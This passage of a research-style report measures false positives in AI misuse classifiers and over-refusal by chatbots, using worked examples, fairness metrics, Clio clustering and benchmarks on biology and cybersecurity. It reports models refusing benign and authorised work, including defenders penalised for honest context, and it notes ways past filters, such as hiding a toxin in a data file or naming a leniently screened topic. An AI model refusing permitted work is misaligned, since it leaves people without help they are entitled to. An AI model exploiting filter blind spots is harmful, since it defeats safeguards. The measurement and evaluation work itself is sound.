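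But the $20 in that example covers only the bank's loss, not whatever the customer loses when a refused card leaves them stranded at a petrol station. Nesse's animal suffers from its own false alarms and benefits from the real ones, so we can expect natural selection to balance the two. With a misuse classifier, the operator sets the threshold, the public gets most of the protection, and innocent users bear much of the harm from false positives. If a refused request costs the operator $10 and the user another $50, the proper threshold in the $1,000 case is nearly 6%, but an operator that counts only its own loss will set it at 1%.

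The rule also calculates the cost of each flag separately, although the same people may be flagged repeatedly. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a user with 200 ordinary conversations a year can expect one false flag. A collector whose 200 conversations are all about poison bottles, with a false-positive rate of 30%, can expect 60. At $10 per refusal, the calculated cost is $600, but by then the collector may have given up on the service, or the operator may have closed the account because of its many flags.

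## Measurement: finding out who bears the false positives

The chatbot service in the worked case has 10 million conversations and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Suppose its classifier gives so much weight to words such as "strychnine" that it flags 60% of the collectors' 10,000 benign conversations. Those 6,000 flags are 12% of the service's 49,995 false positives, while the collectors' conversations are 0.1% of its benign conversations. The over-representation ratio is 12% divided by 0.1%, or 120.

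If the operator stopped all 6,000 false flags on collectors, the overall figures would hardly change. The false-positive rate would fall from 0.50% to 0.44%, and precision would rise from 1.9% to 2.1%. Cutting everyone else's false positives by 14% would improve both figures just as much without helping the collectors.

### From conversations to people

Suppose the 10 million conversations are a year's use by 50,000 people, each having 200 conversations. If every benign conversation had the same 0.5% chance of a false flag, and the errors were independent, 37% of users (0.995^200) would get through the year without a false flag. The other 63% would get at least one, and about 8% of all users would get three or more.

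The false positives on collectors all have the same cause, so they are not independent. If each collector has 20 conversations a year about bottles, there are 500 collectors, and each can expect 12 flags a year on the hobby alone. Everyone else has a false-positive rate of 0.44%, and about 6% of them get three or more flags.

An operator might try to protect innocent users by acting only on accounts with several flags. To see the effect, suppose that 100 people each produce ten of the 1,000 misuse conversations.

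| Accounts that reach the limit in a year | Limit of three flags | Limit of six flags |
|---|---|---|
| People who misuse the service | 100 | 100 |
| Collectors | 500 | 499 |
| Everyone else | about 2,900 | about 14 |
| Share of these accounts that really misuse the service | 3% | 16% |

Raising the limit from three to six spares nearly all the ordinary users but only one collector. If the same number of false positives had been spread randomly across users, only about 28 innocent accounts would reach six flags, and 78% of the accounts over the limit would be actual misusers. Counting flags filters out random errors, but if a classifier makes the same mistake about the same person every week, that person will exceed any limit the operator is likely to set.

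Someone who treats three flags as independent evidence multiplies the odds of misuse by 190 three times, or by nearly 7 million in total. But if the classifier flags 95% of misuse conversations about poison bottles and 60% of benign ones, each flag on that topic multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, and three flags multiply them by about 4.

A flag limit also misses people who misuse the service only once. If 1,000 people each had one misuse conversation, the six-flag rule would catch about two of them.

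In *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008) studied the related choice of how long a security team should wait before acting on an alarm. They worked out the optimal waiting time, but it is difficult to put into practice, so they also derived a simpler "myopic" policy. In their simulations, this policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than both "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of alarms, and a policy based on Bayes' rule.

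Waiting helps if it brings evidence that distinguishes hackers from ordinary users, but watching a bottle collector for another month mostly brings more flags about bottles. An operator can't safely wait at all if one conversation could do the damage.

### Measures of unequal error

An operator who goes looking for the collectors' problem can measure it in several ways, and one of them would miss it.

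| Measure | Collectors and their topic | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 60% | 0.44% |
| Over-representation ratio | 120 | 0.88 |
| False flags per person per year | about 13 | 0.9 |
| Precision | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The false-positive rate by group is the most direct measure of how likely an innocent member of the group is to be flagged. The over-representation ratio equals that rate divided by the overall false-positive rate (60% / 0.5% = 120 for the collectors), so it can change even when the group's own rate does not. If engineers halve the false positives of everyone else, the collectors' ratio rises to 214 while their rate stays at 60%. The ratio shows that errors are concentrated, but it is easy to misread unless the group's rate is reported with it.

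Flags per person is the measure that matters for bans, but the mean across all users, 1.0, doesn't show who gets the flags. Precision by group makes the classifier look almost fair, because a flag about poison bottles is nearly as likely to be right as any other flag.

Researchers on toxic comments often combine group gaps into one number. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) gives the formula for one such measure, the false positive equality difference, which adds up the gap between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate:

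FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR of term t|, summed over all terms t

A rare term counts as much as a common one, so heavy traffic on common terms can't hide it. But this only works if someone has already put the rare term on the list.

All of these figures depend on the threshold. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed measures that use the scores themselves. They worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit, and tested two versions of its Perspective classifier, which scores online comments for toxicity. Three of their measures are areas under a ROC curve, so each gives the probability that a harmful item scores higher than a harmless one. They differ in where the two items come from:

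- Subgroup AUC takes both items from the group. A low value means the classifier cannot tell harmful from harmless within it.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless items in the group with harmful items outside it. A low value means false positives for the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmful items in the group with harmless items outside it. A low value means missed cases.

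Two other measures, the average equality gaps, compare the group's harmless items with other harmless items and its harmful items with other harmful items. They range from −0.5 to 0.5, where 0 means the classifier doesn't shift the group's scores up or down overall.

Borkan and colleagues first tested Perspective on 77,000 simple sentences, half of them toxic, built from templates with 50 identity terms. For "homosexual", the older version had a BPSN AUC of 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence with that word outscored a toxic sentence without it more often than not. The subgroup AUC was 0.98, so the classifier separated toxic from harmless sentences almost perfectly when they all contained the word, but it scored all of them too high. A later version, trained with extra harmless examples, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91.

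An operator can use the two numbers together to choose a remedy. If subgroup AUC is high and BPSN AUC is low, a higher threshold for that topic should remove many false positives while losing little recall. If subgroup AUC is also low, changing the threshold won't help much, and the operator needs a better classifier or evidence from outside the text. But anyone can mention antique glass, and a poisoner who learned that the topic had a higher threshold would mention it to avoid being flagged.

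The same two classifiers showed more bias on real comments than on the templates. The dataset had 1.8 million comments, 450,000 of them labelled for the identities they mention. The later version improved mostly on short comments, where the developers had added most of the extra examples. It did not improve for groups with no added examples, such as black and Asian people. A niche interest would usually have no added examples either, because nobody would know to write them.

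Like AUROC, these measures don't depend on base rates, and they reveal little about the strict thresholds that rare misuse requires.

The template sentences are an example of a swap test, in which a tester changes one word and keeps everything else the same. A tester could ask a chatbot how to clean an antique perfume bottle and then replace "perfume" with "poison". Any difference in the classifier's score must come from that word, whereas a difference between real collectors and other users might also come from the style or length of their questions. But the test doesn't measure how often people ask such questions, and a swap can change the risk. Residue in a poison bottle is more dangerous than old scent, so some difference in score may be justified.

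Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, combined group rates with an intervention of this kind. They gave language models comments that people had judged benign and asked whether each was toxic. About 16% of the comments contained offensive terms, but these accounted for roughly half of GPT-4o's false positives, an over-representation ratio of about 3. The other half contained no offensive terms, so a word list would not have found them.

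To investigate such mistakes, Wang and colleagues had three models invent an author and situation for each short comment, then checked which topics were stronger in the invented scene than in the comment. The scenes drifted further towards debate, conspiracy and politics when a model wrongly called a comment toxic than when it correctly passed one. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer mistakes than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo but had the sharper topic pattern, so a classifier can evidently become more accurate overall while its remaining errors concentrate on fewer subjects. The scenes are indirect evidence of why a model flagged a comment, but in a more direct test, putting a topic cue in front of a comment did shift false-positive rates.

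### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

It may seem odd that precision was almost equal for collectors and everyone else when their false-positive rates differed by a factor of 136. In fact, one largely causes the other. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that four quantities are tied together for any group and any classifier. With p for the group's base rate:

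false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If a classifier has the same precision and recall on two groups with different base rates, its false-positive rates on them must differ. In the worked case, misuse is about 1% of poison-bottle conversations and 0.009% of all others, so the odds of misuse are 111 times as high on that topic. A classifier with equal precision and recall on both groups would flag 49% of benign conversations about poison bottles and 0.44% of benign conversations about anything else.

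The operator could instead equalise the false-positive rates at 0.5%. Flags about poison bottles would then be right 66% of the time and other flags 1.7% of the time, so a reviewer would have good reason to be more suspicious of a flagged collector than of other flagged users. But the classifier would flag only 50 benign poison-bottle conversations instead of nearly 5,000, and most collectors would surely prefer this.

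Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it rated black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Using records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, Chouldechova found that both sides had described the tool correctly. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and recall were the same for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

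Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They set three conditions: a score of 10% should mean a 10% chance of being harmful in every group, harmless people should have the same average score in every group, and so should harmful people. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. This is true whether a program or a person assigns the scores.

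They also proved that the three conditions can be nearly satisfied only in situations close to one of those two special cases. This is less reassuring when misuse is rare. Base rates of 1% and 0.009% are less than one percentage point apart, so a score that gave every conversation its topic's base rate would nearly satisfy all three conditions. Yet any threshold between the two values would flag every conversation about poison bottles and nothing else.

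The theorems don't determine which kind of equality to give up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing based on the consequences of a flag. In its computed example, two groups with base rates of 50% and 30% have fairly similar precision (73% and 69%) but false-positive rates of 27% and 9%. The book argues that equal false-positive rates are the relevant standard for due process in a decision to detain someone, while equal rates of missed cases might be a suitable goal for a test that only triggers a second look.

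Chouldechova's analysis of penalties supports this. If everyone above the threshold gets the same penalty, the difference in expected penalty between innocent people in two groups is the penalty multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates, regardless of precision. If a refusal costs $10, the expected cost is $6.00 for a benign conversation about poison bottles and about 4 cents for any other benign conversation.

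The conflict also doesn't justify a rate of 60%. Perfect prediction, Kleinberg and colleagues' first special case, isn't achievable, but a classifier that better separates the collectors from the poisoners can lower the false-positive rate and raise precision at the same time.

### Finding groups that nobody recorded

Courts record a defendant's race, and comment datasets can have labels for religion or gender, but no service records whether a user collects bottles. An operator therefore has to find the affected groups from the conversations themselves, usually by clustering, which automatically groups texts by similarity.

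Anthropic built a system called Clio for this, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. It works in these steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and extracts "facets", such as the language or a short summary of what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. A second model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. An algorithm called k-means then sorts summaries with similar numbers into clusters.
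3. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each cluster, along with similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and description.
4. Claude groups the clusters into broader categories, up to a few dozen at the top.
5. Analysts explore the result on a map or tree and can colour the clusters by another facet, such as how often the safety classifiers flag them.

To check those classifiers, Tamkin and colleagues sampled 500,000 conversations from Anthropic's consumer service between 31 October and 13 November 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation a "concern score" from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared each cluster's average score with its flag rate and found a correlation of 0.71. Clusters with high flag rates but low concern scores were possible false positives, by a standard close to the harm standard.

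Several such clusters turned up. The classifiers flagged people who wanted advice on a résumé or job application, perhaps because these documents contain many personal details, so requests about them resemble attempts to track someone. The classifiers also flagged people with programming questions related to security or networking, people choosing profile pictures and headshots, and players of the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons discussing the combat statistics of its creatures. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a post about the same work, adds questions about web scraping, which the classifiers occasionally misclassified as hacking attempts.

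Of these, only the game looks much like a niche interest, and job hunting is a very ordinary topic. Someone looking for over-flagged groups would probably not have thought to check résumés, which is a good argument for clustering. But Tamkin and colleagues say only that the classifiers "often" made these mistakes, and don't give the counts needed to calculate an over-representation ratio.

The method can also miss false positives among people like the poison-bottle collectors. Tamkin and colleagues treat the concern score as the truth. Its ranking of 200 conversations agreed well with human ratings (a correlation of 0.84), but the score could still be wrong on particular topics. Clio finds a false positive only if the scoring model gives low concern scores to conversations the classifier flags. If both models wrongly treat talk of strychnine as dangerous, the cluster has many flags and high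 concern, so the flags look correct.

Small groups can also disappear inside larger clusters. A sample of 500,000 conversations from the worked case would contain about 500 on poison bottles, probably enough for a cluster of their own. A hobby a hundredth as common would have about five. Those might end up in a cluster of 100 about valuing antiques, and even if three of the five had flags, the cluster's flag rate would be an unremarkable 3%. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that k-means handles rare, outlying topics poorly.

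Privacy rules can remove small clusters. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how attackers could extract private information from systems like Clio, gives 50 chats as an example of Clio's minimum cluster size. Anthropic's own safety teams run Clio without that minimum, so the rule mostly limits what other analysts and the public can learn. *Urania* (2025) goes further and offers differential privacy, a formal limit on how much any one person's data can affect the output. This protects people with rare interests but also makes it harder to notice when a classifier treats them badly.

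Another way to find false positives is to look for disagreement between models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave the same generated scenarios to many models and filtered for sensitive topics on which their responses diverged. It found numerous false-positive refusals among the biology scenarios, including a refusal of a request for a synthetic biology study plan. This method doesn't need a single model to act as judge, or any private conversations. However, it misses topics that every model refuses, and invented scenarios don't show how many real people are affected.

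### What reviewers and appeals leave out

If human reviewers see only the conversations that the classifier flagged, nobody learns whether the rest were misuse. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the name to Lakkaraju and others (2017), and the idea to older medical research on "verification bias", which arises when doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients. A literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found the same problem in content moderation and financial auditing.

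When misuse is rare, reviewing a random sample of flags gives the classifier's precision. It also gives a close estimate of the overall false-positive rate, because 99.99% of conversations are benign and the operator already knows the total. It can't give recall, because the missed cases are among the unflagged conversations, which nobody reviewed. It also can't give the false-positive rate for the collectors. Reviewers can count 6,000 false flags about poison bottles, but they also need to know how many unflagged conversations were on that topic. They could estimate this by labelling a random sample of all traffic by topic, which is much easier than judging intent.

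Reviewing only flagged cases can also make a topic look worse than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases of misuse involve poison bottles, and the classifier catches 95% of those but only 50% of the rest. The records will contain 95 confirmed cases involving poison bottles and 450 others, so the topic will appear to account for 17% of misuse when its true share is 10%. A classifier trained on those records would become even more suspicious of the topic. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that evaluating a model on a selected population can be especially misleading for measures of fairness. One remedy, described in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), is to have another model predict the missing labels. If that model is also too suspicious of strychnine, its predictions will repeat the classifier's mistake.

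A random audit avoids selection bias. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) used one to look for crises that a classifier had missed in conversations with a mental-health chatbot. Clinicians reviewed 600 conversations, drawn at random from all use, without seeing the classifier's decisions. They found no missed crises, so the study reports an upper bound based on the "rule of three". Under this rule, if a random sample of n contains no cases, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 600 conversations, that bound is 0.5%.

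A random sample of 600 conversations would contain, on average, fewer than one about poison bottles, so measuring a small group requires extra sampling from that group. A small extra sample can be enough if the problem is severe. If the classifier flags 30 of 50 benign conversations on the topic, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 46% to 72%, which is wide but far above 0.5%. With 3 flags in 5 conversations, it runs from 15% to 95%. Precision is much harder to estimate. Among 100 flags about poison bottles, reviewers would find one or two real cases on average, and none about a fifth of the time.

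Searching thousands of clusters also turns up false leads. If 500,000 conversations are divided into 5,000 clusters of 100, and every cluster has the same false-positive rate of 0.5%, about 70 clusters will have three or more flags by chance, at least six times the average rate. The operator has to check any suspicious cluster against new conversations before concluding that its false-positive rate is unusually high.

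Appeals can misrepresent who bears the false positives, though they seem easier to collect because wronged users identify themselves. People appeal only if they know about the flag, think the effort worthwhile and expect a fair hearing. Suppose that 1% of ordinary users' false flags lead to an appeal. If the collectors, who bear 12% of the false positives, are angry enough to appeal 5% of theirs, they will account for 41% of all appeals by wrongly flagged users. If most of them have given up and they appeal only 0.2%, they will account for 3%. The operator could not tell from the appeal records which situation applied.

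User reports of harmful content have similar gaps. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found that confirmed reports on Pinterest correlated only weakly with how much violating content people saw. Some users don't report content they went looking for, and rare kinds of violation produce too few reports to track.

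### Labelling errors and rare events

Pinterest samples its own traffic every day and has a language model label the results. Simple random sampling would waste most of the labels on harmless posts, so the system is more likely to pick items with many views or a high risk score from its safety models. At a fixed budget, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times. The system then weights each item to cancel the uneven odds of selection. Even items with low risk scores have some chance of being selected, so the method avoids the selective labels problem. An operator could study false positives the same way, by sampling heavily from small clusters and correcting for it afterwards.

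The labels contain errors too. When misuse is rare, even a labeller much better than the classifier can produce far more false positives than true positives. Suppose the labeller has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At the chatbot service's true misuse rate of 0.01%, it correctly labels 0.0095% of all conversations as misuse and wrongly labels almost 0.1%. The estimated misuse rate is therefore about 0.11%, eleven times the true rate.

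The standard correction for this, the Rogan–Gladen correction from a 1978 epidemiology paper, requires a precise estimate of the labeller's false-positive rate, which takes a great deal of checking. Suppose people check the labeller on 10,000 benign conversations and find ten errors. The estimated rate is then 0.1%, give or take about 0.06 percentage points, a margin six times the misuse rate the operator is trying to measure. Narrowing that margin to half the true misuse rate would require checking about 1.5 million benign conversations. Dobi and colleagues therefore devote most of their checking to negatives, and apply the correction only when the labeller's false-positive rate is at least about a tenth of the reported rate of violations or when its bias grows too large. They also draw the checked items from the same daily sample, because a labeller may be less accurate on popular or risky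 posts than on a convenient test set.

Human labels are also imperfect. In Pinterest's tests, the majority vote of three trained reviewers agreed with the experts better than a single reviewer did. The experts also found that the model's false positives were usually borderline material and rarely plainly innocent content. Flagging borderline material is still an error under the policy.

Labeling errors seem to distort some guard models' published false-positive rates more than others. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) rechecked its classifier's apparent errors on an English benchmark and found that most of the harmful items the classifier had supposedly missed were mislabeled. Only 3% of its false positives were mislabeled, so nearly all of those were real mistakes. *GLiGuard* (2026) inspected a subset of its own model's errors and judged a notable portion of the false positives defensible. HaloGuard's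 admission is the more convincing of the two, because developers have an interest in finding that the benchmark was wrong.

When an operator measures a particular group, random labelling errors distort the false-positive rate less than they distort precision. Suppose a labeller reviews the 6,095 flags about poison bottles and wrongly calls 5% of the benign conversations misuse. The collectors' measured false-positive rate falls only from 60% to 59%, while measured precision rises from 1.6% to 6.5%. But if the labeller reacts to the topic as the classifier does, and calls 60% of those benign conversations misuse, measured precision rises to 61%. The operator would wrongly conclude that the classifier works unusually well on poison bottles and that misuse is common among collectors. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the general point that observational data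 alone can't distinguish biased labels from a real difference between groups. Telling them apart requires an experiment with conversations whose purpose is already known.

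## Controlled tests: harmless requests on risky-sounding topics

Researchers can be surest of what a request is for when they write it themselves. For these tests, they write or collect harmless requests that share words or subjects with misuse, so that every benign item is a hard negative. They add harmful requests as a contrast, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Then they send both sets to a model and count the refusals.

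Those refusals may come from the chatbot's own training or from a separate misuse classifier that stops the request first. Many tests count the two together, since the user gets no answer either way.

### From XSTest to harder sets

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten ways a safe question can resemble an unsafe one, and 200 unsafe counterparts made by slightly editing the safe ones. For example, "kill a Python process", a routine way to stop a program, became "kill a person". Meta's Llama 2 model, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. Meta dropped those instructions after this and other criticism, and full refusals fell to 14%. A small model from Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions, but it also answered some of the most unsafe ones.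 Röttger and colleagues blamed the false refusals on "lexical overfitting", meaning the models reacted too strongly to particular words.

*OR-Bench* (2024) used automation to build a far larger set. It started from toxic requests, rewrote each one in five ways and kept the versions that an automated moderator judged safe, which gave 80,000 prompts. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of them. Newer models refused far fewer, so the benchmark also has a hard subset of prompts that several leading models had rejected. This subset is good for comparing models, but its refusal rates are a poor guide to how often models refuse ordinary requests, because it contains only prompts that models had already refused.

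XSTest has since become too easy. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets in August 2026. The models themselves refused at most 2.8% of XSTest's safe questions. They refused 6% to 33% of the prompts in the hard subset of *OR-Bench*, and 15% to 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of benign prompts. The low refusal rates on XSTest may mean that models now read context better, or that developers have trained them on its questions, which have been public for three years.

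Jordan also separated the models' own refusals from blocks by the provider's classifier, which mattered most for Claude Opus 5. On the hard subset, the classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts and the model refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for nearly three-quarters of the unanswered prompts. Across all ten sets, it blocked about 9% of the prompts labelled benign and 22% of those labelled harmful, so a block multiplied the odds that a prompt was harmful by only about 2.6. This comparison is a little unfair as a test of the classifier, because the harmful sets cover many kinds of harm and the classifier may target only a few.

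### Biology questions

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the largest of the 2026 biology tests. As Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe it, 15 experts with PhDs wrote all 542 prompts, and each prompt needed consensus approval after three rounds of review. The experts sorted them into three groups:

- 249 prompts ask for information that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as how to obtain a dangerous live virus. Models should refuse these for all ordinary users.
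- 149 prompts concern research with a legitimate use and a notable potential for misuse. Models should refuse these for the general public but could answer verified scientists.
- 144 prompts are benign, and models should always answer them.

This test counts a refusal as a false positive if it breaks SecureBio's proposed policy, which sorts topics into groups ranked by the harm an answer could do. "How to isolate virus from bat guano?" is in the second group, so refusing an unverified ecologist who asks it counts as correct. The same refusal would be a false positive if judged by the ecologist's intent.

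Marshall and colleagues sent every prompt ten times to each of 52 models between April and July 2026. Three of the models also judged, by majority vote, whether each response contained what the user had asked for. Refusal rates on the harmful prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models refused fewer than 2% of the benign prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily protected models. Sonnet 4.6 refused 23.7% of benign prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21.3%, and several others refused between 10% and 14%.

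SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes these refusals in its summary as mistakes at the edge of risk rather than blanket refusals of biology, but its detailed results only partly support this. The test deliberately includes 60 benign prompts on subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as the history of biological weapons programmes, and Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 23 of them (38%). But it also usually refused 10 of the other 84 benign prompts (12%), a rate that a student asking ordinary biology questions would notice. Those 10 included three of the six prompts on protein engineering.

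Recall and the false-positive rate can improve separately. SecureBio retested four models on 2 July with the same prompts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of harmful prompts, up from 45.5% in May, while its refusal rate on benign prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points. Over the same weeks, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 67% to 52%. Google's change came with new blocks outside the model. Users of either service would have had no way to know about the changes.

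In November, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested 13 models on the same prompts, and none refused more than 2.8% of the benign ones. Beam refused 64.6% of the harmful prompts, the second-highest rate in the group, so at most one of the 13 could have been as strict as Sonnet 4.6. The low refusal rates on benign prompts therefore don't show that the strict models have become more lenient.

### The same task with a different protein

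For *RefusalBench*, a swap test, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of each of 47 computational tasks, mostly in protein design. The benign version uses a human protein. The borderline version uses a protein from a dangerous pathogen, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. They assigned proteins to these categories by applying fixed rules to public databases, so the labels don't depend on anyone's judgement of a particular prompt. The dual-use versions still describe legitimate research, so refusing them isn't necessarily right by the intent standard.

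These are the refusal rates for five of the 19 models in May 2026:

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign tasks as Opus 4.6. It could not improve on the dual-use tasks, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them. Grok 4.20 refused fewer tasks overall than either Opus version but was better at distinguishing benign tasks from dual-use ones.

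Refusal rates also varied by task. Overall, the four Claude models refused 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of benign requests to design an enzyme, although all these requests concerned human proteins. Their safeguards seem to have responded to how close a task came to making something, as well as to its topic.

In this test, Weidener and colleagues measured a 57.9% refusal rate for GPT-5.5 on benign prompts. On BioTIER, which SecureBio first ran on the model in the same month, it refused at most about 2% of benign prompts. BioTIER's benign prompts are mostly short conceptual questions, while the protein tasks ask for working methods. GPT-5.5 evidently has no single false-positive rate for biology, so a developer could truthfully quote either figure.

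Some of the disagreement between the tests may come from something other than the prompts. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the benign protein tasks, yet in BioTIER it refused fewer than 30% of the harmful prompts. A gap that large suggests that the two teams accessed the model or scored its output differently, so the 91.5% figure is somewhat doubtful.

### Hazards hidden in the data

An attacker who expects a filter will avoid alarming words, and *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) is a test designed around this. Fourteen subject experts wrote its 107 tasks for AI agents, which can open files and run software, and the team reviewed the tasks internally. The 61 routine tasks come from published research and often contain words like "pathogen". The 46 red-team tasks are fictional and read like normal laboratory work, but the attached data contain a hidden hazard. In one,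 the user asks for help producing a protein, and only the sequence file shows that it is a toxin.

Sixteen combinations of model and agent software each ran every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks, and nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. Most refusals came from the providers' filters. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

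The experts put suspicious words in the harmless tasks and kept them out of the harmful ones, so any system that relies on wording will flag the harmless tasks and miss the harmful ones. The harmful tasks are a fair imitation of what a careful attacker would write, but many people who misuse a chatbot are probably blunter. On BioTIER's more openly worded requests, the strictest Claude models refused about 95% of the harmful prompts. The results on the experts' tasks therefore don't mean that current safeguards do more harm than good.

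Wintermute and colleagues also say that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe". They compare refusals with what scientific journals have already published, and by that standard a model that refuses these tasks is stricter than peer review. Some of the refusals might be defensible if judged by potential harm instead.

The team then asked the agents to judge whether each task was safe instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of red-team tasks, up from 13%. But in one setup, GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of routine tasks, compared with 4% when it was asked to do the work. The filters blocked so many requests that few decisions were left to study, and the small gain in correct refusals could be noise.

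### Testing the classifiers alone

Companies don't publish their filters, so outsiders usually see only the combined result of filter and chatbot. LatchBio, a biology software company that also helped to write BioSecBench-Refusal, tested six guard models that anyone can download in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*. It used 33 of the red-team tasks and 40 of the routine ones, pasted the data files into the text, ran each guard three times and used the majority decision. No chatbot was involved, so every flag came from a classifier.

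| Guard model | Red-team tasks flagged | Routine tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |
| Shieldstral, strictest threshold | 24% | more than half |

The likelihood ratio is about 1.4 for Llama Guard 4 and below 1 for the others. A ratio of 1 means a flag carries no information, and with so few tasks, none of the first three ratios is clearly different from 1. Shieldstral, a new model from Mistral, gave the routine tasks a higher mean violation score (0.072) than the red-team tasks (0.005), so changing its threshold could not have helped.

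The guards also made many of the same mistakes. Four routine tasks were each flagged by five of the six guards: a set of tools for editing *Salmonella*, a genetic method for controlling malaria mosquitoes, a study of a meningitis virus, and a DNA construct for a mouse model of multiple sclerosis. For each task, both guards were wrong in 10 of the 15 possible pairs, so using a second guard to check the first would often repeat the mistake.

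LatchBio thinks that the guards react to the names of diseases. This is plausible but unproven, because the company did not rerun the tasks with the names swapped. The categories the guards assigned look arbitrary. Qwen3Guard labelled the mosquito project "Sexual Content", and Llama Guard 4 applied its weapons category to legitimate research 34 times and to real threats three times.

Extra reasoning didn't reliably help either. The model gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before it decides. On routine tasks, the median length of that reasoning was 321 words when the decision was wrong and 202 when it was right. For the mosquito project, the model first described the work as defensive and then flagged it for being too specific.

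Most of these guards were not designed to screen biology. LatchBio reports that only Llama Guard 4 lists biological weapons among the things it looks for. The test is good evidence against using a general-purpose guard to screen biology, but weak evidence about filters that a company has trained on biology.

### Defending computer systems

The closest equivalent in cybersecurity is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which uses 2,390 real prompts from an American college competition where students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The organisers had authorised all of this work, so every refusal is a false positive by the intent standard.

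Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most, at 19.5%. Students got no useful answer 44% of the time when asking how to secure a system, and 34% of the time when analysing malicious software. The models never refused requests to analyse logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

Vocabulary doesn't fully explain the refusals, though. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from attack words and claims of authorisation alone, they did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.57. Predicting from a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning instead gave 0.83. Students who use the word "payload" also tend to ask for different things from those who don't, so the words alone don't account for the gap between 30.5% and 11.2%.

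The result on authorisation is more convincing. Students who said they were defenders or that the competition was official had a higher refusal rate (21.8%) than those who did not (11.6%). When the researchers removed those statements from the prompts, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The honest explanations had apparently made the requests look more suspicious, perhaps because attackers often give the same ones.

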